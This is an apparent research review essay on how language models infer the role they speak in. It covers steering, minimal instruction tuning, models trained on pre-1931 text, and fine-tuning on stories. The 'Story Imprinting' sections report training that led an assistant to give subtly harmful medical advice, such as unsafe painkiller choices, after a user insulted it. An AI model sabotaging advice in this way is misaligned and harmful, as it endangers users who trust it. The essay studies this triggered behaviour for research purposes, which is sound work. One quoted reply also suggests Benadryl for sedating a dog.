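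Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested five personas that models normally avoid, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the speaker would say a given statement, each answered as the persona would answer it. The researchers measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question. As they added examples, this probability rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Each further example counted as slightly weaker evidence than the one before, so the models updated more slowly than Bayes' rule would if the examples were independent clues.

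They also steered the models, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. The numbers came from comparing the activity for answers that match a persona with the activity for answers that don't. Steering towards the persona moved the whole curve, so that fewer examples were enough. Bigelow and colleagues explain both effects with one equation:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

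Here c is the persona, c′ is anything else, and x is the set of examples. The examples change the last term, and steering acts like a change in the prior, the first term on the right. The researchers fitted this account to the models' behaviour at some steering strengths and used it to predict their behaviour at others. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.98.

The close fit shows that the behaviour follows the pattern Bayes' rule predicts, but a network could produce that pattern by other means. The models were also tuned, mainly Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the examples were in chat format. Post-training may have given the models an unusually strong prior against these personas, so we can't assume the figures hold for base models.

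*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reads the estimate from the internal activity of twelve existing models. It treats each persona as a hidden task and tracks the weight on each one as the prompt fills with first-person statements from a single persona. It also identifies a problem that affects all such work. In Andreas's encyclopedia, the correct prior is one third for each type of author, but nobody knows the correct prior or posterior over personas for a model trained on the web, so researchers can't check whether its estimate is right.

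### Steering base models towards the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* bears more closely on what an assistant is to a base model. The researchers began with tuned models. They had each model play 275 characters, including editors, gamers and oracles, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each character. Each model also answered the same questions as its default Assistant. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each set of answers, then subtracted the characters' average from the default Assistant's. The difference is a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which activity becomes more like the default Assistant's.

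They took this direction from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the internal activity of the corresponding base models. They then gave each base model five sentence openings to complete. Three were about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to", "I exist to") and two were about character ("I would describe myself as", "People would say I am"). They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength, and another language model sorted the completions into categories.

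Steering towards the Assistant led both base models to write more often as people in supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants. Religious and spiritual purposes became much rarer, and character descriptions used words like "friendly", "kind" and "helpful" more often. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

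The categories make it hard to judge the researchers' conclusion that the association with AI came only after pretraining. None of the ten categories for purpose covered machines, so a speaker who claimed to be a chatbot would probably have been counted as "other". But the researchers chose the categories after seeing summaries of the completions, which suggests that such speakers were not common. The openings also favour people, since text that begins "My job is to" is mostly written by people with jobs.

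A more basic worry is that the direction came from a tuned model, so the experiment may have built in its own result. Adding the direction forces the base model towards its closest match to the tuned Assistant, even if the base model would hardly ever write that way unprompted. If steering acts like a change in the prior, as Bigelow and colleagues argue, the experiment can't show how likely the role was before steering, because steering overrides that probability.

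Adding the direction to two separately developed base models produced a recognisable kind of person in both. If post-training had created the direction from nothing, adding it should have produced gibberish or no consistent change. So the direction evidently had a meaning before post-training, though the experiment can't show how often a base model would shift in that direction on its own.

A second comparison in *The Assistant Axis* has a similar weakness. The researchers gave the base version of Gemma answers that the tuned version had written in various roles, and recorded the base model's internal activity as it processed them. The main direction that distinguished the roles was nearly the same in both versions, with a similarity of 0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical. This shows that the base model can tell an analyst's writing from a bard's. But because the tuned model wrote all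 the answers, the comparison doesn't show which role the base model would take on in its own writing.

### Whose "I" is it?

To a base model, "I would describe myself as" is the opening of someone's text, perhaps a job application or a dating profile, and the "I" refers to the author. The completions in *The Assistant Axis* therefore show what kind of author the model predicted, and are not evidence that it took itself to be a therapist.

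A base model may have no view of itself. Andreas argues that a model trained on the writing of people with incompatible beliefs has no reason to hold any belief of its own, and "I am a machine" is another statement on which those people differ. Shanahan and colleagues likewise write that a base model has no "true authentic voice". When a user gets a chatbot to issue threats, they argue, this shows that the model can support a threatening character, not that the character was there all along. Neither argument rules out that a network could develop some representation of itself, but a base model doesn't need one to behave as it did in these experiments.

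Even a confident estimate of who is speaking can leave it unclear what they will say, because the speaker may be a character someone wrote. A chatbot's lines can come from a product manual or from a thriller, where the novelist may need the chatbot to turn on its owner. In the invented example, the label "Assistant:" raised the probability that the speaker was a chatbot to 98 per cent. That figure includes chatbots from both kinds of text, and they could give very different advice about a child's fever.

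## How much instruction turns a base model into an assistant?

If a base model can already write as a helpful speaker, turning it into an assistant should take little instruction. The amount depends on what counts as an assistant. At a minimum, the model has to answer when its turn comes instead of continuing the user's text. It should also do what the user asks, and developers now expect an assistant to know that it is an AI. A model can do one of these things without the others.

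*Becoming self-instruct* (2023) measured only whether models answer. Its score compares the number of answer-like replies with the number that continue the prompt. It deliberately ignores quality, so an answer counts even if it is wrong or claims to come from a human. Most experiments on minimal tuning judged the quality of the replies, but hardly any asked the model what it was.

### A thousand examples

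In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. They tested this by fine-tuning LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts and replies (about 750,000 tokens), without preference optimisation.

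Three quarters of the examples came from text that people had written for one another. These were 400 Stack Exchange questions with their top answers, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 pieces from a Reddit community for creative writing. The researchers wrote 200 more examples and adapted the other 50 from a collection of language tasks. They discarded Stack Exchange answers that used "I" or "my" or referred to other answers. This removed many signs that a particular person was writing on a forum, but kept that person's way of explaining things.

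Crowdworkers compared the model's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They judged the model's replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases and at least as good as those of Bard, then Google's chatbot, in 58 per cent. They also tended to prefer the model's replies to those of a model of the same size that the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

All 1,000 training examples were single exchanges, yet the model could hold a conversation for a while. In ten live chats, it failed on 15 of 42 turns. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, 20 of them adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and retrained the model from the start. It then failed on 1 of 46 turns. Ten chats are a small sample, but the improvement is large for 30 added examples.

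The model was less reliable at answering as an AI. When a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food, the reply began, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." The model took its turn and addressed the request, but it wrote as a person who had drugged dogs. The researchers had filtered first-person answers out of the Stack Exchange data, so the habit of claiming personal experience probably came from pretraining.

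### Three examples and no training

Askell and colleagues had already made base models act as assistants by placing fourteen conversations in the prompt. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did the same with a 671-word prompt containing three examples and a short description of a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. They wrote the sample replies in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary.

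GPT-4 scored replies to ordinary requests from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored replies to harmful ones, for 1,000 requests in total. With a prompt that included examples, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the version its developer had tuned. Llama 2 7B, a weaker base model, averaged 4.33 with the same prompt and 4.47 after tuning. With a plain template and no examples, the base version of Llama 2 7B averaged only 2.90.

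Lin and colleagues also examined where tuning changes a model's choice of words. They took replies from a tuned model and checked how its base model would have ranked each token given the same preceding text. For Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were often words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of a reply.

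That pattern fits role inference. At each step, the base model could read everything the tuned model had written so far, so the opening words had already shown it what kind of speaker was answering. The test therefore doesn't show that the base model would have produced 77.7 per cent of the reply by itself. The remaining tokens may also be hard to get right. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves, but knowing which moves to change could still be very complicated.

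Prompting also worked less well in longer conversations. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) found that, on a test of 80 multi-turn dialogues, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model beat models ten times its size that had only a prompt or LIMA's 1,000 examples. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that extending Lin and colleagues' three examples to two turns each improved the replies, but adding more two-turn examples did not help further.

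### Learning to answer without seeing the questions

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on LIMA's replies but left the user's turn empty, so the training showed what a good reply looks like but not which request it answers. They then compared each model with one fine-tuned on the full LIMA examples, using another language model as the judge. A score of 50 per cent would mean the two were equally good.

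They also tried training on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title.

| What the model was tuned on | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA replies without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

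A model trained only on poems could write a sensible answer about how US states got their names. But the mathematics model often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, the format used for results in its training examples. The chess models were the exception, answering almost everything with a list of moves.

One explanation is that the base models could already match replies to requests. Hewitt and colleagues gave them a request with two good replies, one of which belonged to a different request. Llama 2 gave the right reply the higher probability 80.4 per cent of the time before tuning and 77.4 per cent after it. But before tuning, it gave other kinds of text, such as a further question, a higher probability than any answer.

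If so, crude changes might be enough to make answers come out on top. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by multiplying the base model's probabilities by those of a tiny hand-written model:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The hand-written model's three rules make stopping gradually more likely, discourage repeated tokens, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules, Llama 2 scored 24.4 per cent, about the same as after training on poems or mathematics. One of the 15 words was "I", which the rules made much less likely because the base model tended to use it to refuse requests.

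The label "assistant" wasn't responsible either. When the researchers replaced "user" and "assistant" in the template with "A" and "B", the Llama model trained on replies alone still scored 41.8 per cent.

None of these results shows how much the models had already learned from other assistants. Developers increasingly add instruction data to pretraining, which would make it less surprising that little tuning suffices. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately added such data, but its web text could still contain assistant chats that users had posted.

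### Where a few examples are not enough

The superficial alignment hypothesis covers abilities as well as format, but the evidence supports it less well on abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data. Formatting mistakes in mathematics and multi-step questions mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more data. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each model and task.

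They also trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, either LIMA's or school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 per cent of a set of such problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4 per cent of the time. A model can therefore sound like a good assistant while still being poor at the task, which casts doubt on the earlier results, since several of them relied on similar judgements.

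*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by retraining only a model's output layer, the last step, which turns its internal activity into token probabilities. This reproduced the safety of a tuned model, but not its performance on mathematics or on questions that test truthfulness.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* argues that these disputes come partly from a vague hypothesis and proposes a measure that makes it precise:

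C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T, given a model θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, and its length in bits measures how much information the adaptation adds. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the experiments give upper limits on it. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the untuned Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent on the school mathematics problems. To reach their best scores on following instructions, the base models needed programs of a little over a megabyte. Most of these experiments used a version of Olmo 3 from before mid-training, when its developers had not yet added their collections of chats.

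On this account, Raghavendra and colleagues are right that the last few points of accuracy can take a lot of training, but a model can gain most of its accuracy with very little. Full post-training then makes the same performance much easier to reach. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed 25 million bits to reach its best score on instructions, while the tuned version gained little beyond about 10,000 bits. The tuned model had already trained on data for the test, which may explain part of the gap.

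These studies support the claim that a little tuning brings out a way of answering that the model already learned in pretraining. They provide less evidence about where it came from, because all the models were pretrained on text from the modern web and could have learned it from people, other chatbots or articles about AI.

### A model from 1930 with a judge from 2026

One way to separate these sources is to train a model on text written before computers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. That text contains many examples of people answering questions, but no chats with AI assistants.

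Ordinary post-training data would have introduced modern knowledge and a modern idea of what an assistant is. Levine and colleagues therefore made their first examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. These books are easy to turn into requests and replies, since a sample letter declining an invitation, for example, can be the reply to a request for one. The sources included *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* from 1859 and a letter-writing manual from 1900.

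Levine and colleagues then used modern models to make talkie better at following instructions. They generated requests to summarise documents, give information and continue conversations, and talkie wrote several replies to each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which replies were better, and they trained talkie on these judgements using direct preference optimisation. During this stage, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed new instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, they had talkie converse with Claude Opus 4.6, selected the better conversations and fine-tuned talkie on them.

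The starting score of 2.0 suggests that the manuals alone produced a rather poor assistant, at least by Claude's standards. The increase is harder to interpret because Claude was the judge in training and also scored the result. Talkie may have become better at following instructions, better at writing what Claude likes, or both.

Claude's preferences affected how talkie writes. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles after this stage, using the numbered lists common on modern websites. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and they hope to use models trained on old text as judges in future. Their filters had also let some later text into the pretraining data, so talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

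### Members of Parliament as assistants

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep all modern language out of the assistant's replies. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's library.

Each reply in the post-training data was built from a passage in an old document. Every word in the reply had to occur in that passage or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", and every number had to occur in the passage. A program discarded replies that broke this rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. A reply could hardly include the phrase "as an AI language model", because no passage from before 1913 would contain the necessary words.

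Luo and colleagues kept 1,000 single exchanges, following LIMA. Claude Opus wrote the requests to fit the finished replies, and people checked them for modern knowledge. A modern model therefore influenced what the user asks but not the wording of the assistant's replies. Another language model had also ranked the candidate examples, so modern preferences still influenced which replies remained.

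They added 30 multi-turn dialogues, as Zhou and colleagues had done. Half came from catechisms and writers such as Lucian and Dickens. The other half came from debates in the British Parliament between 1853 and 1864, with the speeches copied word for word as the assistant's replies. The pretraining corpus also included parliamentary debates, but in these dialogues the model was supposed to play one side.

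A second version of TypewriterLM used far more data. Luo and colleagues trained the base model to write a request that would fit a given reply, then used it to produce 287,860 pairs of requests and replies.

The researchers tested how well the models could answer by asking them about historical events from before each model's cutoff date. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. Under the relaxed standard, a correct detail was enough.

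| Model | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| talkie, tuned | 34.5% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.2% | 20.3% |

The small set of examples more than tripled TypewriterLM's relaxed score, and using 280 times as many didn't raise it further. A thousand examples can't have covered many of the 576 events in the test, so most of the gain must come from teaching the model to answer with what it already knew. This is good evidence that a model can learn to answer questions from a little tuning without having read about AI assistants. Talkie's larger gain is harder to interpret because its tuning included encyclopedias and conversations with Claude.

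Following instructions precisely was harder. Luo and colleagues used 263 prompts from IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. Talkie followed 22.6 per cent of the individual instructions under strict marking. That is low, given that *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* got 26.6 per cent on the full test by adapting a network that had no pretraining, though the prompts and scoring may not be comparable. The version of TypewriterLM with 1,030 examples did significantly worse than talkie on all four measures, and the version with 287,860 did significantly worse on only one.

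Talkie is nearly twice as large as TypewriterLM and learned from almost five times as much text, so its lead may have little to do with Claude's feedback. A judge preferred the version of TypewriterLM tuned on 1,030 examples to GPT-1900, whose tuning used replies written freely by modern models, in 46.5 per cent of comparisons. Modern replies evidently aren't necessary for this level of performance, though TypewriterLM had the advantage of being larger than GPT-1900.

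### What do these models say they are?

If a model infers its role from its training data, one trained only on old text should describe itself as a person. People give the answers in its pretraining data, and nothing in a reply from an etiquette manual suggests that the speaker is anything else. Levine and colleagues and Luo and colleagues tested their models' knowledge and ability to follow instructions, but neither team reports testing what the models say they are.

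In one anecdote, a forum user asked talkie to describe itself "in human terms", and it replied that it was a man born in Virginia in 1856 who had studied law and never practised. The reply fits the prediction, but it is a single reply, and a modern assistant might also invent a biography if a user asked for a description in those words.

Researchers have tested modern models more systematically. The forum post *who do llms self identify as* describes a survey of 190 models that excluded services that insert hidden text before the user's message, because that text could include the model's name. A test of talkie would need to take the same precaution and ask neutral questions many times.

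An answer would also have to consider what talkie picked up from Claude. The post *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports fine-tuning OLMo-3-32B on replies from different sources. The model identified itself as Claude in 2.8 per cent of samples after training on human replies, and in 52.8 per cent after training on replies from Claude Sonnet 4. Replies from some other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had little such effect. OLMo-3-32B could have read about Claude in pretraining, whereas talkie could have learned that such a thing exists only from its post-training. TypewriterLM is the better model to test, since the vocabulary rule kept modern descriptions of AI out of its replies.

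*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a scoring guide that shows how a judge might classify the answers. The guide was written for modern models that fine-tuning may have given a 19th-century persona. One of its conditions is that the model treats a year in the 1800s as the present, and dodging the question doesn't count. For talkie and TypewriterLM, a judge would have to score the period and the kind of speaker separately. A model could believe the year is 1913 because its knowledge ends there, without having a settled view on whether it is a person.

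Levine and colleagues have built a control for such a test. They trained a second base model with the same design and amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web text, and they offer it for comparisons on their release page, talkie-lm. Researchers could tune both models on the old manuals alone, without Claude's feedback, and ask each one what it is. If only the modern model called itself an AI, it would have learned that from the web, because the manuals never mention AI.

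## Does an assistant copy the people in conversations it only reads?

Researchers can test whether an assistant copies people it only reads about by inventing human characters with a habit so odd that no developer would teach it to an assistant, training a model on text about them, and checking whether the model shows the habit in ordinary chats.

*Story Imprinting*, from September 2026, describes several experiments of this kind. In one, a model was fine-tuned on stories in which certain characters start talking about bees whenever somebody tells them not to do something. The Assistant then often did the same with users who wanted help with a barbecue or bathroom tiles.

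### From dialogue to story to chat

The researchers made each story in two steps. A language model first wrote a dialogue between two human characters, usually one who wants help and one who gives it. A model then added third-person narration around the spoken lines without changing them. Separating the steps let the researchers give similar dialogues different narration.

The researchers used the finished story as the Assistant's reply to a request for a story that never mentioned the odd habit. To test the result, they mostly had another model play a user in multi-turn conversations. A judge model then scored the Assistant's replies.

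The stories are about 500 to 1,000 words long and aren't much like published fiction. In one, a woman asks a colleague how long lemon-tahini bowls will keep in the fridge, and warns him not to use a contaminated dataset. He agrees, then tells her that crows hide food partly according to how shiny the wrapper is. He keeps advising her about shelf life and bacteria, and adds more facts about crows.

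### Harmful advice after an insult

The experiment on harmful advice used a behaviour that post-training is meant to prevent. In the "sabotage" stories, a helper stays calm and friendly after an insult but starts giving subtly harmful advice. In the benign stories, nobody is rude and the advice stays good. The researchers built three sets of 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 were sabotage stories, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set.

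The researchers tested the models on twelve situations that weren't in the stories, such as adjusting an insulin dose or dealing with a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The simulated user was either polite throughout or insulted the Assistant once. With 100 sabotage stories, 1.7 per cent of the set, the Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. With only benign stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with a rude user. The most confident and harmful replies made up 9.1 per cent of replies to rude users after 100 sabotage stories and 27.5 per cent after 2,000.

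Some of this has a less sinister explanation, because an assistant that gives way too easily may take an insult as a rejection of its advice and withdraw a sensible warning. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fixed messages. In one scenario, the user asks what pad thai is like and mentions, among other personal details, a serious reaction to the painkiller naproxen. The next message insults the Assistant's writing style, then asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a headache. Ibuprofen is related to naproxen and could set off the same reaction, but the Assistant has given no earlier advice on painkillers that it could withdraw.

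In this test, GPT-4.1 hardly ever recommended the unsafe option after 100 sabotage stories. After 2,000, it did so in all four scenarios, at rates from 8.4 to 64.4 per cent, so the 16 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The 100 stories may mainly have made the model quicker to give way to an angry user, or the habit may appear only in longer conversations. Those explanations fit the 2,000-story result less well.

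The researchers repeated both tests with Kimi-K2.6. In the fixed-message test, the model trained on 100 sabotage stories made unsafe recommendations in 3.2 to 21.5 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario. But the version trained only on benign stories also made them in 12.6 per cent of cases in the painkiller scenario, often by suggesting the safe drug first and a small dose of the other if that failed. After training on 2,000 sabotage stories, the model recommended the unsafe option outright.

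### A dislike that nobody mentions

Characters in stories also have attitudes they never state. To test whether these transfer, the researchers wrote dialogues in which a helper either works on spreadsheets with someone or comforts them after a loss. The helper's advice is always good, and only the narration hints at what the helper enjoys. In one story, the helper's fingers pause mid-keystroke when spreadsheets come up, but the helper still answers willingly and correctly. The researchers used two models to screen the stories and removed any that either model flagged for naming a preference in the narration.

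Kimi-K2.6 was fine-tuned on 4,000 stories of each kind and then asked which of two tasks it would rather do. The table shows how often it chose the first task in each pair.

| Choice | No stories | Neutral stories | Helper likes spreadsheets | Helper dislikes spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets over emotional support | 36% | 43% | 66% | 16% |
| Logic puzzles over comforting books and films | 38% | 36% | 61% | 32% |

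No character in the stories chose between two tasks, so the model can't have copied the choice. It must have picked up something about the helper's attitude and expressed it in a new way. The second row suggests that this attitude extended beyond spreadsheets, at least in one direction, though stories about disliking spreadsheets barely changed the choice between puzzles and comforting books.

After training on stories about liking spreadsheets, GPT-4.1 chose them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent before training and 19 per cent after stories about disliking them. But neutral stories also made it much less likely to choose spreadsheets, so only the effect of the stories about liking them is clear. The choices were also one-letter answers to a direct question, and an assistant that says it would rather not do spreadsheets may still do them just as well.

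### Which characters have the most influence

A web corpus contains many kinds of people, and an assistant can't resemble all of them. To compare their influence, the researchers mixed two sets of 4,000 stories, each with a different kind of character. For example, when someone forbids them to do something, helpful characters might start talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. A second version of the dataset swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

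After this training, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful character's habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. The gap was smallest when the other character was a polite person asking for help. In that case, the model showed the helper's habit about 30 per cent of the time and the help-seeker's about 20 per cent.

This smaller gap matters for conversations on the web because a forum thread has both a person asking and a person answering. The Assistant picked up more habits from the speaker whose role it plays in chats, but it also picked up some from the other speaker. Each story was a single reply, so training had covered both characters' lines equally.

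The Assistant had evidently learned both habits, since it switched to the dismissive character's animal when a system message told it to be dismissive. In another experiment, the rival character was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply in French. As the researchers added these features to the system message, the Assistant shifted from the ordinary helper's habit towards that character's. This looks like role inference applied to new material, because the model associates each habit with a kind of speaker and produces the habit when it writes as that kind of speaker. However, telling the model to act as a saboteur or a peer mostly weakened the helper's habit without bringing out the rival's.

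In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters didn't influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans. This is surprising, because the Assistant still calls itself an AI. A character's helpfulness seems to matter more than whether it is an AI or a human.

### The same story with a different mug

Helpful and dismissive characters differ in many ways besides attitude, including how much they say. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers wrote stories with a blank for a university's name, which appeared only on objects such as the helper's mug or sweatshirt. They filled in either an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. When the other person said they were confused, helpers from one group of universities began mentioning otters, and helpers from the other group began mentioning octopuses.

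GPT-4.1 took up the elite helpers' animal in 49.6 per cent of conversations and the other helpers' animal in 21.7 per cent. It still took up the elite helpers' animal more often when the animals were different or there was less narration, but the gap ranged from 28 percentage points down to 3. With Kimi-K2.6, the gap was at least 32 points at one learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the model) and about 3 at a higher one, too small to be a clear difference.

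The researchers don't know why the university matters. The Assistant may resemble people from elite universities because it is an expert on so many subjects, or representing it as such a person may have helped the model during post-training. Another possibility is that the model defers to prestige, though the researchers cite earlier work in which a source's credibility had little effect on whether a fine-tuned model believed it.

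They also tested beliefs, using stories in which characters argue for either putting future generations first or helping people alive today. GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8 per cent of the time when the elite characters favoured the future, and 21.1 per cent when they favoured the present. In a separate test with pairs of charities, the fine-tuning itself had a much larger effect than the characters' elite status. Untuned GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused charity 16.3 per cent of the time. That rose to 69.2 per cent after stories in which both camps had an equal mix of universities, and only to 71.8 per cent when the future-focused characters were elite. Training on the debate moved the model much further than the mug experiment did, and the balanced stories don't explain why it moved towards the future.

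### More than repeated words

A model could pass some of these tests by learning a pattern of words. If "crow" often follows soon after "don't" in the stories, the model may carry that pattern into a chat. *Story Imprinting* accepts that this happens but argues that it can't explain the main results. Insults and bad advice take different words in every situation, and the test situations were new. The characters who disliked spreadsheets never said so. A pattern of words would also produce bees and crows equally often, whatever the speaker was like.

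In another test, the trigger came in the user's first message, earlier than it ever did in the stories. The Assistant still favoured the more assistant-like character's habit, though it showed the habits less often overall.

Their own explanation is that the model matches internal states. They write it as

L_T(story) → B generalises to L_T(chat) → B

where L_T is the model's internal state just after the trigger T, and B is the behaviour that follows. The more similar the state in a chat is to the state in the stories, the more likely B becomes. A helpful character who has just heard "don't do that" puts the model in a state rather like the one it is in when a user says the same to the Assistant.

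The idea fits the results, but it doesn't yet predict much. The researchers inferred the similarity from which habits transferred rather than measuring it inside the model, so "similar" partly means "the kind of character whose habits transfer".

Copying here means that the Assistant worked the bees or the bad advice into its replies, not that it became Selcuk from the test kitchen. It usually still answered the question, and said it was an AI if asked. Kimi-K2.6 occasionally started telling a story, and the researchers left those replies out of the rates for rival characters. GPT-4.1 almost never did this. The copying also complicates Marks and colleagues' account of how post-training selects a persona, because a story about somebody else isn't direct evidence of who the Assistant is.

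### Was the model only reading?

Training a model on stories written as the Assistant's replies is closer to having it rehearse the characters' lines than to having it read a forum. The best answer to this objection comes from a replication in which the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 Base directly on the rival-character stories as plain documents, with no chat template and no assistant.

Each prompt supplied a speaker. One used Askell and colleagues' sample dialogues with a helpful assistant, and another introduced Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. The helpful assistant favoured the habit of the more assistant-like character in all five pairs. Fred leaned towards the dismissive and sarcastic characters, though he still preferred the helper's habit to the peer's or the help-seeker's.

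This experiment comes closest to learning from third-party conversation. The model learned to predict a text about two other people, and when it later wrote as a speaker who resembled one of them, that speaker took on the character's habits. So the transfer doesn't require training on text in an assistant's turn.

The effect may depend on concentrated training data. Mixing the stories with text like that used in pretraining substantially weakened the effect in the base model, though simpler habits survived mixing with ordinary chat dialogues. The synthetic stories are also far more regular than real conversation. Every sabotage story links an insult to bad advice, whereas people on the web respond to insults by arguing, apologising or leaving. Web text therefore gives a model much less evidence linking helpful people to any one reaction.

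The order of training differs as well. In *Story Imprinting*, the stories mostly came after post-training, so post-training could not weaken or remove what the model learned from them. To settle the question, researchers would have to add such stories to pretraining, run the usual post-training, and then test whether the model still shows what it learned from the stories.

### Speaking as someone else

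In *Story Imprinting*, the model narrates other people's conversation. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used a system message to tell the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. They then trained it to answer questions like "What went through your mind?" with short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus.

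Each set of about 343 replies expressed one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The replies almost never named the belief. Wu and colleagues trained ten open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on 96 situations, each with six possible replies. A model's choice was the reply with the highest score:

score(r | c) = (1/|r|) Σₜ log p(rₜ | c, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

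Here c is the situation and question, r is a reply, and |r| is its length in tokens, included so that long replies aren't at a disadvantage. On kinds of question that weren't in training, such as how the person copes or why something happened, choices matched the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time, up from 16.7 per cent.

The change carried over into other roles. The models kept between 44 and 88 per cent of it when they had no system message or one saying "You are a helpful assistant". It also affected an unrelated task, answering factual questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. Models trained on the belief of being incapable chose that option 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on questions that both versions answered correctly when that option was absent. "I don't know" occurs in 4 of the 343 training replies, so the models were unlikely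 to be repeating it.

Wu and colleagues then presented the same sentences in other ways, for example as the thoughts of somebody called Sam. The table shows how many percentage points the models moved towards the trained belief.

| How the sentences appeared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
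| The model's own written thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Sam's thoughts had 75 to 81 per cent of the effect of the model's own replies, and more than a thought record in the first person. The word "I" therefore isn't what makes the beliefs transfer. (The formats differ in other respects too, so the exact ranking may not mean much.)

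Training on Sam's thoughts changed the models' judgements about Sam somewhat more than their judgements about themselves, and training on their own replies did the reverse, but these differences were small. The models' judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed by a similar amount. The models seem to have learned mostly how people in general react and applied it to everyone, including themselves. If so, a model could pick up a belief from someone else's conversation without mistaking that person for itself.

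As in the story experiments, mixed data weakened the effect. Replacing some replies with ones that expressed a different belief made the result less specific than replacing them with neutral replies did. A web corpus resembles the mix of different beliefs, because it contains many people with conflicting beliefs about themselves.

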